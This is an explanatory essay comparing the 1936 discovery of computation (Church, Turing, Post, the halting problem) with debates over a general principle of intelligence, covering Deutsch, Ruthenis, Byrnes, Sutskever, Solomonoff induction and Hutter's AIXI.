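# Is there an undiscovered general principle of intelligence, as computation once was?

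## The question, and what was discovered when computation was discovered

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across a very wide range of domains, including unfamiliar ones. Humans have it to some degree, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried for some seventy years to build machines that have it too. They disagree about whether there is a general principle of intelligence, a compact idea that would explain general intelligence or show how to build it. Some of them cite computation as a precedent. People had calculated for thousands of years without an exact idea of what calculation is. Then, within a few years in the 1930s, a handful of logicians supplied one, and it turned out that a single machine could do the work of all calculating machines. A similar discovery about intelligence may still be ahead, it may already have been made, or there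 may be nothing of the kind to find. Judging the comparison requires knowing what the logicians were looking for and what they found.

### Hilbert's decision problem

The definition of computation was a by-product of the search for a method. In a 1928 textbook, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would determine, in finitely many steps, whether any given formula of the functional calculus is valid. This is the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem. The functional calculus, now usually called first-order logic, is a formal language for statements that use "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some". A formula is valid if it is true whatever its symbols for properties and relations stand for. Kurt Gödel showed in his 1929 dissertation that every valid formula can be proved from the axioms, so the problem is equivalent to determining whether a formula has a proof.

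Hilbert's circle regarded the decision problem as "the main problem of mathematical logic", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* gives two reasons. A mathematician who searches for a proof and fails has learned little, since the statement may have no proof or the search may have missed it. A decision procedure would settle whether a proof exists. Heinrich Behmann, another of Hilbert's assistants, said in a 1921 lecture that with such a "philosophers' stone" mathematicians could leave proving theorems to labourers. The procedure would also show whether mathematics is free of contradiction, a worry after Bertrand Russell and others had found paradoxes in set theory. Mathematicians would run it on a statement and its negation to see whether both have proofs.

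Procedures existed for fragments of the language. If a formula uses only "and", "or" and "not", a truth table lists every combination of true and false for the simple statements in it and shows whether the formula is true in every case. Another procedure handled formulas that mention only properties ("x is red") and not relations ("x is larger than y"). Hilbert thought a procedure for the rest of the language would be found in time. In 1927 John von Neumann suspected that no general procedure existed, but he admitted that he had no idea how to prove it. A year later G. H. Hardy told an audience in Cambridge that he expected no general procedure and was glad of it, because mathematicians would have nothing left to do if they had one.

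He was stuck because showing that no procedure exists means making a claim about every possible procedure, including those nobody has thought of, and that requires an exact definition of a procedure. A rough idea is enough for showing that a procedure does exist, since others will recognise one when they see it. The rough idea also worked well enough in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions for what logicians call an effective method: it consists of finitely many exact instructions; following them without error produces the result after finitely many steps; a person could follow them with only paper and pencil; and doing so takes no insight or ingenuity. The last condition matters most, but it leaves "insight" unexplained.

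### Several definitions of one notion

Alonzo Church (1936), in *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, proposed to replace the rough idea of computation with an exact one. His lambda calculus is a language with one essential operation, substitution. The expression λx[M] stands for a function, and applying it to an input N means rewriting M with N in place of x. Whole numbers are also functions. The number 1 is λab.a(b), "apply a to b once", the number 2 is λab.a(a(b)), "apply a to b twice", and so on. A function of whole numbers is *lambda-definable* if there is a formula F such that, for any whole number m, writing F in front of the numeral for m and substituting until nothing remains to substitute leaves the numeral for the function's value at m.

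Gödel had put forward a quite different definition in lectures at Princeton in 1934, and he credited part of it to the French logician Jacques Herbrand. Here one specifies a function by a finite list of equations, and one calculates with only two moves: put a numeral in place of a variable, or replace an expression by another that an equation has shown to be equal to it. Addition takes two equations, where S(x) is the number after x:

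x + 1 = S(x)

x + S(y) = S(x + y)

To find 2 + 2, we write the second 2 as S(1). The second equation then gives S(2 + 1), the first turns 2 + 1 into 3, and S(3) is 4. A function is *recursive* if there is a list of equations like these that yields exactly one value for each input.

Lambda-definability is defined through substitution in formulas and recursiveness through solving equations, but a function is lambda-definable exactly when it is recursive. Church credits this result chiefly to his student Stephen Kleene. The harder half of the proof, that every lambda-definable function is recursive, uses Gödel's method of assigning a number to each formula. Rewriting a formula then amounts to doing arithmetic, and one can check that the arithmetic is recursive. Church took the agreement between two such different definitions as a reason to think that they fit the informal notion of effective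 calculability, and he proposed that "effectively calculable" should mean recursive, or equivalently lambda-definable.

Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) analyzes what a person doing a calculation can do at any one moment. At the time, a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living. The person's paper can be treated as a single strip of squares, since the two dimensions of a page are only a convenience. The person can use only finitely many different symbols, because among infinitely many some would differ too little to tell apart, and for much the same reason only finitely many states of mind matter. The person can take in only a limited number of squares at once. Nobody can tell at a glance, for example, whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. Any step can be broken into smaller ones that each change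 one symbol or shift attention by a limited distance. For readers uneasy about "states of mind", Turing gave a second version that replaces them with written notes. After every step, the person stops, leaves a note about how to go on, and forgets everything.

If we grant all this, a simple device, which Church named the Turing machine, can do the clerk's job. It reads and writes symbols on an unbounded tape, one square at a time. For each state of the machine and each symbol it can read, a finite table specifies what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next.

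Turing learned of Church's proposal while preparing his paper, and in August 1936 he added an appendix outlining a proof that his machines compute exactly what lambda calculus can define. Meanwhile, Emil Post in New York had devised nearly the same device without knowing of Turing's, and he described it in *Finite Combinatory Processes* (1936). In Post's version, a worker walks along an endless row of boxes and marks or erases a stroke in one box at a time.

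### A small machine, and one that can imitate it

A row of n strokes represents the number n, and the machine starts in state 1 on the leftmost stroke. Its table needs only two lines to add one stroke to the row.

| State | Symbol on the square | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stroke | stroke | one square right | 1 |
| 1 | blank | stroke | none | 2 |

On a row of three strokes, the first line applies three times and moves the machine to the blank square at the right-hand end. The second line then makes the machine write a fourth stroke and enter state 2. The table has no line for state 2, so the machine stops. The same two lines work for a row of any length, so a finite table can determine infinitely many answers. Adding two numbers is hardly more difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a table with four working states that adds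 by filling the gap between two rows of strokes and then erasing the surplus.

Turing saw that one can write any such table as a string of letters. In his code, state number i is a D followed by i copies of A. Symbol number j is a D followed by j copies of C, so that, if the blank is symbol 0 and the stroke is symbol 1, they are D and DC. The letters R, L and N stand for a move right, a move left and no move, and a semicolon closes each line. The stroke-adding machine then becomes

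DADCDCRDA;DADDCNDAA;

and if one puts a digit for each character, as Turing did, it becomes the number 31323253173133263117. Every machine has a number of this kind. More to the point, a string of letters can stand on a tape, where another machine can read it.

Turing's universal machine does this. Its tape begins with the string for the machine to imitate. After the string it keeps a running record of that machine's situation: the contents of the tape, with the current state written just before the symbol on the current square. Then it repeats one cycle. It finds the latest record and marks the state and the symbol there. It goes through the lines of the description, comparing letter by letter, until it finds the one that begins with the same state and symbol. It writes out a new record with the changes that this line prescribes, and starts again. For the stroke-adding machine on a row of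 two strokes, the successive records are

DADCDC : DCDADC : DCDCDAD : DCDCDAADC

and the last of them contains three strokes.

The universal machine doesn't have to become more complicated to imitate a more complicated machine. Its table is finite and fixed (Turing printed it on a few pages), and a harder job requires only more tape and time. The machine can imitate every other machine of its kind when given that machine's description, a property logicians call universality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes its two parts, a memory that holds both instructions and data and a mechanism that reads and carries out the instructions, as a bare-bones logical model of almost every modern digital computer.

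### The limit that came with it

Some machines stop and others run forever. For example, a machine that always moves one square to the right never stops. It would be useful to have a general test, a machine H that takes the description of any machine and an input, and outputs "yes" if that machine eventually stops on that input and "no" if it does not.

Suppose H exists. Then one can build a machine C that takes the description of a machine M and uses H to find out whether M stops when its input is M's own description. If H answers "yes", C loops forever. If H answers "no", C stops. Now suppose C is given its own description. If C stops, H must have answered "no", which means that C does not stop. If C runs forever, H must have answered "yes", which means that C stops. Both cases are contradictory, and since C can be built from H, H cannot exist.

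That is the modern form of the argument. Post added stopping to the machine; Turing's own machines print the digits of a number without end, and he wanted to know whether one can test if a given machine will go on printing digits forever. His proof shows where the impossible machine gets stuck. Suppose the test exists. Then we could build a machine that goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, uses the test to pick out the numbers that describe machines that print forever, and prints the first digit of the first such machine's output, the second digit of the second's, and so on. This machine also prints forever, so its own number is among those it picks out, and it will eventually reach it. If it is the thousandth machine picked out, it must then print the thousandth digit of its own output. The only instruction for finding that digit is to find that digit, so the machine never gets past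 it.

Turing next returned to Hilbert's problem. He first showed that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a 0. He then wrote, for each machine M, a formula of the functional calculus that has a proof exactly when M ever prints a 0. A decision procedure for formulas would therefore also determine whether any given machine ever prints a 0, so no such procedure can exist. Church had reached the same conclusion a few months earlier using lambda calculus, in which no general method can determine whether the substitutions in a given formula ever end. Hilbert and Ackermann removed their hopeful sentence from the 1938 edition.

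The result rules out a single method for all formulas, but not methods for narrower classes of formulas. Turing remarked that one might still work out any given stretch of an uncomputable sequence, but that new stretches would eventually require an essentially new method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that computer scientists today use many procedures for different parts of logic and mathematics.

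### A thesis that nobody can prove

This settles Hilbert's problem only if Turing machines can carry out every possible procedure. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything that is calculable by rule in the informal sense. The converse is easy to show, since a machine's table is a list of exact instructions that anyone could follow with a pencil. A proof of the thesis would need exact definitions of both notions, but "calculable by rule" is informal. Turing granted that all arguments for the thesis must be "appeals to intuition". Church said his definition was justified only as far as any formal definition of an intuitive notion can be.

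The arguments are nevertheless good. Turing offered three kinds: his analysis of how a human clerk calculates, the equivalence of his definition with Church's, and many examples of numbers his machines can compute, including π, e and every real solution of an algebraic equation. Logicians have since devised many other formal models of calculation that can compute the same things.

Equivalence alone did not convince everyone, perhaps rightly, because several definitions can share one mistake. Church wrote in a letter of November 1935 that Gödel regarded his proposal as "thoroughly unsatisfactory". In his paper, Church argued that any step-by-step method computes a recursive function, but he had to assume that each single step is recursive. He added in a footnote that without some such assumption it was hard to see what exact meaning "algorithm" could have. Turing argued for what Church had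 assumed, by breaking the steps down until each was too simple to require any ingenuity. Gödel then changed his mind, and he later called Turing's analysis correct "beyond any doubt".

Logicians continued to disagree about what kind of truth the thesis is. Post called it a "working hypothesis". He objected that Church, by presenting it as a definition, concealed a discovery about the limits of human mathematical power, and that doing so "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". He planned to devise wider and wider formulations and show that each reduces to the first. If that succeeded, he thought, the hypothesis would become a "natural law". Gödel thought Turing had at last brought the concept of computability into focus. In a 1946 lecture quoted in *Formalism Freeness* (Kennedy, 2013), he said the concept was important because its definition is absolute, "not depending on the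 formalism chosen". One can change the symbols, the number of tapes or the whole style of definition and still get the same computable functions. Provability, by contrast, depends on the system, because adding an axiom can make more statements provable.

The Church-Turing thesis concerns only what a human being could calculate by rote, given unlimited time and paper. Later writers have attached its name to claims about physics and the mind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that some of these are very distantly related to anything Church or Turing proposed.

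### Four senses of "principle"

What would it be to do the same for intelligence? The phrase "general principle of intelligence" can stand for at least four things.

A general principle of intelligence can mean a *definition or measure*, which would establish what intelligence is and perhaps how much of it a system has. The counterpart in computation is the statement that a function is computable if some Turing machine computes it. We can have a good measure of something and know little else about it, just as people used thermometers long before physicists understood heat.

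A general principle of intelligence can mean an *ideal standard*, a description of what a perfect learner or agent would do with unlimited computing power. A well-known candidate is Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that weights every computable explanation of the data by its simplicity. No machine can carry it out exactly. *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) observes that general-purpose learners of this kind fit into a hundred lines of code, given infinite computing power to run them. This leaves open whether anything equally general can run on real hardware, and whether it would be simple.

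An engineer is more likely to mean a *learning algorithm that can be built* and that can learn to work in very many domains with a practical amount of resources. Such an algorithm could be produced without any understanding of why it works, as brains were by natural selection.

Finally, an *explanatory theory* would show why some systems, whether brains or machines, have general intelligence and others don't, and would let us predict how well a new system will perform. It might not help us build intelligent systems, just as astronomers can explain stars without being able to make one.

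Turing's definition of computation came with a design for a computer, the same universal machine that settled questions in logic. This was not inevitable, since Church's definition picks out the same functions without describing a machine. Even Turing's design existed only on paper and assumed unlimited tape and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some computable functions might need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. Salamon and colleagues treat the Church-Turing thesis as only a partial account of why general-purpose computers are practical, because it ignores running time, memory and program length. People had to build real computers to find out that they are useful for so many tasks.

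With intelligence, people may well find one of the four without the others, and the writers discussed in later sections often mean different ones. A wiki page, *Secret sauce for intelligence*, collects the forms of a long dispute among AI safety researchers. Some ask whether building a general AI would take a few insights or many small ones. Others ask whether intelligence has low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Others ask whether people can understand its core, or whether it is a single technology, like a car, rather than a name for many things together, like a city. These questions can have different answers. For example, a blind search might find a short program for intelligence that nobody can understand, which would provide an algorithm but not a theory.

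Researchers hold three main positions. Some think the principle is still undiscovered, and that general intelligence will require a conceptual advance comparable to the one of 1936. Others think the principle is already known, either as a mathematical ideal or as the practice of training simple learning methods with more and more computing power and data. A third group thinks there is no single principle, because what people call general intelligence is a collection of many abilities, each suited to a particular kind of problem.

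## The view that the principle is still undiscovered

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", joked that human-level AI would take an Einstein or two, some Maxwells and a fraction of a Manhattan Project. He was implying that ideas mattered more than money and machines. Several people still hold this view, but they disagree about which idea is missing and why we should expect one to exist.

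### A theory of how people create explanations

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, set out his view in *Creative blocks*, a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon. In the shorter version that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published, he writes that research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with general intelligence, has made no progress whatever in six decades. He is nevertheless certain that AGI is possible. His argument goes roughly like this:

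1. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object, in as much detail as one likes.
2. The human brain is a physical object, and it creates new explanations.
3. Some program could therefore create new explanations too, so AGI is possible.
4. Programmers write every other kind of program by specifying what counts as a correct output. Nobody can do this for a program that creates new explanations.
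5. So AGI will not come from adding abilities to existing programs or training them towards fixed targets. It requires a theory of how thinkers create explanations.

The first premise, unlike the Church–Turing thesis, is a claim about physics, and Deutsch says he proved it in the 1980s using the quantum theory of computation. If it is true, it shows that a suitable program exists, but it doesn't indicate how to find the program or how long it would take to run.

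Only the fourth premise is unusual. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, quotes an example from the full essay. A customer who orders a program for converting temperatures can list the right answers. If the customer tried to do the same for a program that explains dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity astronomers detect, every explanation on the list would already be known. A program that printed one of them would not have created an explanation.

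Seven years later, Deutsch used chess to make a similar point in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. He says chess programs have improved since Turing designed the first one in 1948 because programmers found better ways to confine them to moves likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could choose the most interesting move over the winning one, or invent a different game. Its goals would be ideas like any others, which it would create and revise. He therefore thinks AGI researchers will have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

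Deutsch takes his outline of the missing theory from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people gain knowledge by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Even copying someone requires guessing, since a person who watches another cut a groove in a piece of wood and fill it with dry kindling has to guess what the groove is for. Bayesian updating, which means adjusting the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in, can help choose among guesses but can't produce a new one. Deutsch infers from Popper that all thinkers, human or artificial, must create explanations in fundamentally the same way. But Popper's account is not an algorithm, and Deutsch admits that accepting it would not by itself tell anyone what to program.

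He also suspects that the missing idea is small. Humans have the ability and apes don't, he says, so the information for it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He therefore finds it plausible that "just a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough", although it will have to be "one of the best ideas ever". But a reader on LessWrong pointed out that if intelligence needs four ingredients and chimpanzees have three, the difference in DNA has to supply only the fourth, while someone building a machine has to supply all four.

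Readers in the same discussion also attacked the fourth premise, and I think they found its weak point is not the one Deutsch defends.

Deutsch shows that nobody can list new explanations in advance, but a programmer may need only a way to test them. A program could generate hypotheses about dark matter and check each against the data. Another reader replied that there are too many possible hypotheses for this to work, and that calling creativity a search is like defining sculpture as a search for a pleasing arrangement of atoms. That objection is fair, but it makes the search too slow rather than impossible. Deutsch, following Popper, denies that there is any criterion of truth for explanations, so he would not accept agreement with the data as a sufficient test. His fourth premise therefore depends on a contested philosophy of science.

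Another difficulty for this conclusion is that natural selection produced thinkers without a theory. Deutsch asked in 2019 whether researchers could do the same by letting ape-like programs evolve in a virtual world. He objected that success would involve vast suffering and make the experiment the most immoral in history. But if the experiment might succeed, it is a possible route to AGI without a theory, even if it is a bad one.

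Large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text and usually get further training by trial and reward, have not changed Deutsch's mind. In a 2025 podcast interview, Sana's *David Deutsch*, he says that they let him write perhaps twice as fast and that he hopes they will go much further, but that their direction is "almost the opposite" of the one that leads to AGI. A summary of an undated Cambridge talk, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge creation and its risks*, includes the same claim. In his view, brains, chess programs and LLMs all run on universal computers and differ only in their programs. He holds that AGI is the one kind of program that nobody understands "even in principle".

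When the interviewers asked Deutsch what a sign of progress would be, he said it would be a book or paper, not a machine. It would state what characterises an AGI and explain why any program with that property would be one. So he is looking for an explanatory theory, and he expects a definition and a working program to follow from it. He would not count anything a language model did, however impressive, as that sign.

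### A threshold like the one in computation

Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, argues from mathematics. He writes about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, and he believes that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. He grants that this looks odd when human thinking is so messy. His argument can be put in five steps:

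1. Some capabilities are all-or-nothing. Universality, which he calls Turing-completeness, is one of them: a system that falls just short of it can't imitate all the others.
2. Some capabilities have only one correct form. A few simple requirements on reasoning under uncertainty are enough to fix the rules of probability.
3. Humans have an all-or-nothing capability of this sort, since they can model any mathematical object and therefore anything that mathematics can describe.
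4. Any agent in a world too large to fit in its mind needs the same capability.
5. So general intelligence is probably a single thing, which a system has or lacks and which takes the same form wherever it occurs.

For the second premise he refers to the physicist E. T. Jaynes. One of Jaynes's requirements is that two ways of working out the same thing must give the same answer. The probability that it rains and the bus is late, for instance, can't depend on whether one starts with the rain or the bus:

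P(rain) × P(late, given rain) = P(late) × P(rain, given late)

A reasoner who breaks such rules ends up contradicting itself.

The third and fourth premises rest on abstraction. Nobody can follow every trader's decisions, but people can think about a market, just as they can think about a chess strategy without keeping every move in mind. Objects at each higher level of abstraction follow their own rules. A ball behaves quite unlike the particles in it, and the rules of storytelling have little to do with those of grammar. According to Ruthenis, an agent can't know in advance what rules it will meet at the next level, so it must be able to learn any rules. Some systems are too complex to hold in a human head, but he regards that as only a limit on how much people can keep in mind, which pen and paper can ease.

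The mathematical examples are analogies. They show that all-or-nothing capabilities exist and that reasoning can be forced into one form, but not that general intelligence is an example of either. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, which is open to doubt because an agent that could learn many kinds of rules, but not all, might get by perfectly well.

One reader asked what we should expect to see if there were no sharp threshold, and added that the threshold for Turing-completeness is extremely low. Ruthenis answered that animal minds would be far more varied. Octopuses, for example, would often carry out successful plans that no human could understand. But people seem able to work out why any animal does what it does. This is some evidence that humans can understand more than other animals can. It is weaker evidence for a threshold, because an ability that grew gradually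 could also have left humans far ahead.

He doesn't think language models have crossed the threshold, though they can appear to. For example, a model told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked for 3 + vulpnftj answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen that word used as a variable. He suggests that the model has a ready-made procedure for arithmetic with a slot for the variable's name, and above it more abstract procedures, for solving equations and for mathematical reasoning in general, each with its own slots. A model with enough of these procedures can respond sensibly to nearly any prompt while adapting only in ways that its training prepared it for. On this account, it lacks a means of making new procedures when the old ones fail.

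Ruthenis admits that this is hard to check. He says that language models unnerve him and make him re-examine his assumptions. If a model plays a newly invented game well, the game may just resemble others in its training data. Inventing a new field of science on the spot would be conclusive, but he thinks only a system far beyond human ability could do that. He also concedes that there may be a limited number of truly different kinds of problems. In that case, a big enough stock of procedures would amount to general intelligence without the single core he argues for, though he calls this a possibly ruinous way to get there.

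He uses "principle" to mean an algorithm whose form follows from mathematics, much as the rules of probability do. He expects that some future training process could assemble this algorithm inside a neural network before anyone understood it. The algorithm might look unimpressive at first, as modern humans did during the thousands of years they spent hunting and gathering before they built civilisations.

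### An algorithm that the brain already runs

Steven Byrnes studies the brain in the hope of making brain-like AI safe. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which nobody has yet found. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden leap from unimpressive AI to AI far beyond human ability.) His standard for AGI is practical: an AI should be able to write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of revenue a year, with no human help. Groups of people do this without angels stepping in to assign tasks and keep the project on track. His case can be laid out as follows:

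1. People found companies, do science and fly to the moon without outside help, so some algorithm can do these things.
2. One brain design, with little change since our ancestors parted from those of chimpanzees, was enough for all of them. None has any direct connection with tasks on the African savannah, so the design must be a general way of learning.
3. The design is fairly simple, because the instructions for it fit in a rather small genome.
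4. Language models do not have this algorithm.
5. There is therefore a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm still to be discovered.

Byrnes locates the algorithm mainly in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning system of about 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers, though the evidence for this uniformity is disputed. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do. Byrnes points out that a correct and complete theory could be turned into a simulation that sees, talks, reasons and runs companies. No existing simulation comes close to this, so he concludes that no one has the right theory.

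Because of the second premise, Byrnes thinks nobody, human or AI, will have to do separate research to fit AI to each industry. Many economists expect people to do this research, and many AI researchers expect AI to take it over. Byrnes expects AI to learn new work as people do. No one has to breed a new kind of human to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot, because a person can try it and get much better within hours.

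On the fourth premise, Byrnes says that language models get their power almost entirely from imitating human text, which brings quick results but naturally limits them to what humans already know. Children, by contrast, ask about puzzling things they hear instead of repeating them. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them even created one, which a language model trained on no grammatical text would not do. These examples are a good reason to think that children and language models learn differently, but they don't show that language models can't reach the same abilities by another route. Byrnes says outright that he will not argue for that belief in the essay.

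He does say what he expects, in unusual detail:

- Training a human-level AI from scratch will take about one consumer graphics card, with roughly a thousandth of the computing that went into the largest language models of 2022.
- Once the new approach does anything impressive at all, getting from there to superintelligence, which outdoes humans in essentially every field, will take perhaps 0–30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario.
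- The change will take two years at most, and may happen within a single training run.
- The new approach will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", counting from 2025.
- Language models will never build a billion-dollar company unaided, whatever further training or supporting software they get.

He is more confident in some of these views than in others. He says that nobody knows the timing, and that he could be wrong about language models and others should prepare for that possibility. He also addresses why no one has found a much better algorithm, if one exists, by giving examples of simple ideas that people found surprisingly late.

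In a long comment on the essay, a critic granted much of this but still expected a slower transition. Modern language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, yet they took years of work to reach their present abilities. The critic expected early versions of a brain-like algorithm to be inefficient, and companies to run them on huge clusters and combine them with language models long before anyone could train one on a graphics card. The critic also used Go as a test case, estimating that AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, would need 30 to 300 times more computing to go from a skilled human's level to well above the best human's. Byrnes had argued in the essay that a slower transition would require some bottleneck, and he couldn't see one. In his view, researchers who had the broad outline could take the remaining details from some 100,000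 papers on the brain.

The critic's point about language models is a good one because it separates two claims that the essay treats as one. The brain may well run an undiscovered algorithm that is simple to write down, but people could still develop it gradually, since even a simple algorithm can take a long time to perfect. Byrnes uses "principle" to mean a learning algorithm that people can build, and he would count it as found once a machine ran it, even if nobody could prove why it worked.

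### Models that generalise worse than people

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and spent years building these models, also thinks that something basic is missing. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, quotes him as saying that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". To generalise is to do well on cases unlike the ones a system learned from. The Israeli business newspaper Calcalist reports that he thinks the solution is to discover a fundamental principle of machine learning.

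Sutskever thinks researchers have not found the principle because the field turned to scaling. A forum post, *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), summarises his division of the field's history into research from 2012 to 2020, scaling from 2020 to 2025, and research again from 2026. Scaling means using more computing power, more data and larger models while keeping the method much the same. He says companies liked it because it was a low-risk way to spend money, and so, in the passage that Calcalist quotes, "everyone started to do the same thing". He expects a further hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what the models can do.

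*Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduces another passage that bears on what a principle would be for. In it, Sutskever says that a human is not an AGI, because humans lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning. He is using "AGI" for a machine that arrives already knowing how to do everything. He also imagines a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows very little but is an eager student. If general intelligence is the ability to learn, the teenager has it. Byrnes similarly describes AGI as the ability to figure out what one does not yet know.

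Sutskever's experience is a good reason to take his diagnosis of poor generalisation seriously. But the problem doesn't show that a single principle is missing, because a dozen modest improvements together might fix it just as well. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion but made little about its work public, so outsiders can't examine any solution it may have.

### Where these writers disagree

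Sutskever is looking for a better principle of machine learning. Deutsch would say this search is misdirected, because training a program to meet an objective can't produce an AGI. Byrnes is closer to Sutskever. He compares the algorithm he thinks is missing to AlphaZero, because both learn from scratch. Deutsch, by contrast, uses game-playing programs as his standard example of what an AGI is not.

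Deutsch and Ruthenis agree that all general thinkers must work in fundamentally the same way, but they disagree about what that way is. Ruthenis takes probability theory as his model of correct reasoning, while Deutsch thinks that weighing hypotheses leaves out the hard part, which is inventing them. They also differ over goals. Ruthenis thinks every step of general reasoning aims at some outcome, although the outcome can be anything. Deutsch thinks external rewards and punishments would be "poison" to a creative mind. Their views may be closer than they sound, since a mind could pursue a goal at each step and still change its goals over time.

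They differ most about what would follow from the discovery. Byrnes imagines the equivalent of a million very fast copies of John von Neumann, able to share thoughts directly. Deutsch, asked about a billion copies of himself, said that having two might be an advantage, but that copies would want the same job and people are valuable because they differ. He also holds that humans can think anything an AGI can, given enough time and memory. Ruthenis accepts this, but fears that an AGI with even a slight lead over humans in speed or memory would be dangerous.

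They would also react differently if a language model founded and ran a billion-dollar company by itself. Byrnes would have been wrong about language models, but the brain would still be running an algorithm that nobody understands, perhaps a far more efficient one. Ruthenis would have to conclude either that training had assembled the core of general intelligence or that a large enough stock of ready-made procedures can run such a company without it. Deutsch would still want a published theory of how general intelligence works.

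## The view that the principle is already known

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, has offered a theory of general intelligence since 2000, although Deutsch thinks no one has published one yet. Hutter's course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, list some elegant theories beside what they explain: quantum electrodynamics for chemistry, superstrings for the universe, and his own "Universal AI" for superintelligence.

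Other people think the principle is a practical rule that came out of engineering: use general methods of learning and search, and give them as much computing power as possible. Hutter's theory is the easier of the two to test, because it has exact definitions and people have proved theorems for and against it.

### Solomonoff induction

The theory begins with prediction. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but gives 58 when k is 5. People answer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler. Philosophers call this preference Occam's razor, and a machine can apply it only with an exact measure of simplicity.

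Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, proposed one in the 1960s. He judged an explanation by the length of a program that prints the data on a universal Turing machine, the device that can imitate every other. His method, Solomonoff induction, has four steps:

1. List every program for the universal machine, written in 0s and 1s.
2. Give a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of spelling it out with ℓ tosses of a fair coin. Each extra bit halves the weight.
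3. Cross out every program whose output does not begin with the data so far.
4. Predict the next bit by a weighted vote of the remaining programs.

Suppose the data so far are 010101 and, to keep the example small, only three programs fit. The lengths here are invented.

| Program | Length | Weight | Share of the total | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print 01 over and over | 5 bits | 1/32 | 86% | 0 |
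| Print 010101, then only 1s | 8 bits | 1/256 | 11% | 1 |
| Print 0101010, then only 0s | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 3% | 0 |

The weights add up to 37/1024. Two of the programs print 0 next, and together they have 33/37 of the total, so the probability of a 0 is about 89%. If the next digit is 0, the second program is eliminated and the first one's share rises to 97%. If it is 1, only the second program is left, and the method predicts 1s from then on. A complicated program starts with little weight, but it is eliminated only if its output doesn't match the data.

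In symbols, if x stands for the bits so far and xb for the same bits followed by b:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

P(b comes next, given x) = M(xb) / M(x)

In the example, M(010101) is 37/1024 and M(0101010) is 33/1024. The real sum has infinitely many terms.

If a program of K bits generates the data and we always guess the bit with the greater weight behind it, we make at most K mistakes, however long the sequence. Each wrong guess eliminates programs with at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at 1 or less, and it can't fall below 2^(−K) because the program that generates the data is never eliminated, so it can halve at most K times. If the third program in the table were the true one, we would make no more than ten mistakes. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, considers it fair to say that sequence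 prediction has a universally optimal solution.

### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure

Hutter extended this method to agents, which act as well as predict. In each cycle k, the agent takes an action aₖ and receives a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ. Its aim is to collect as much reward as possible by the last cycle, m. Hutter calls the ideal agent AIXI, and it chooses its action like this, where the brackets show what each operation ranges over:

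aₖ = argmax[aₖ] Σ[eₖ] … max[aₘ] Σ[eₘ] (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ[q] 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- q is a program for a possible world. The last sum runs over all programs that respond to the actions a₁ … aₘ with the percepts e₁ … eₘ, and everything before cycle k has already happened.
- ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits, so simpler worlds get more weight, as in Solomonoff induction.
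- rₖ + … + rₘ is the reward from now until the end.
- Each Σ[e] adds up the percepts that might come next, and each max[a] picks the best action at that point.
- argmax[aₖ] is the action, among those available now, that leads to the highest total.

The alternation of sums and maxima makes AIXI plan. Legg and Hutter give the example of a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a reward of 1/32 in the first cycle and 1/64 in the second. Climbing earns nothing in the first cycle, but sliding down earns 1/4 in the second. An agent that maximises only its next reward stays at the bottom forever, while one that looks two cycles ahead climbs.

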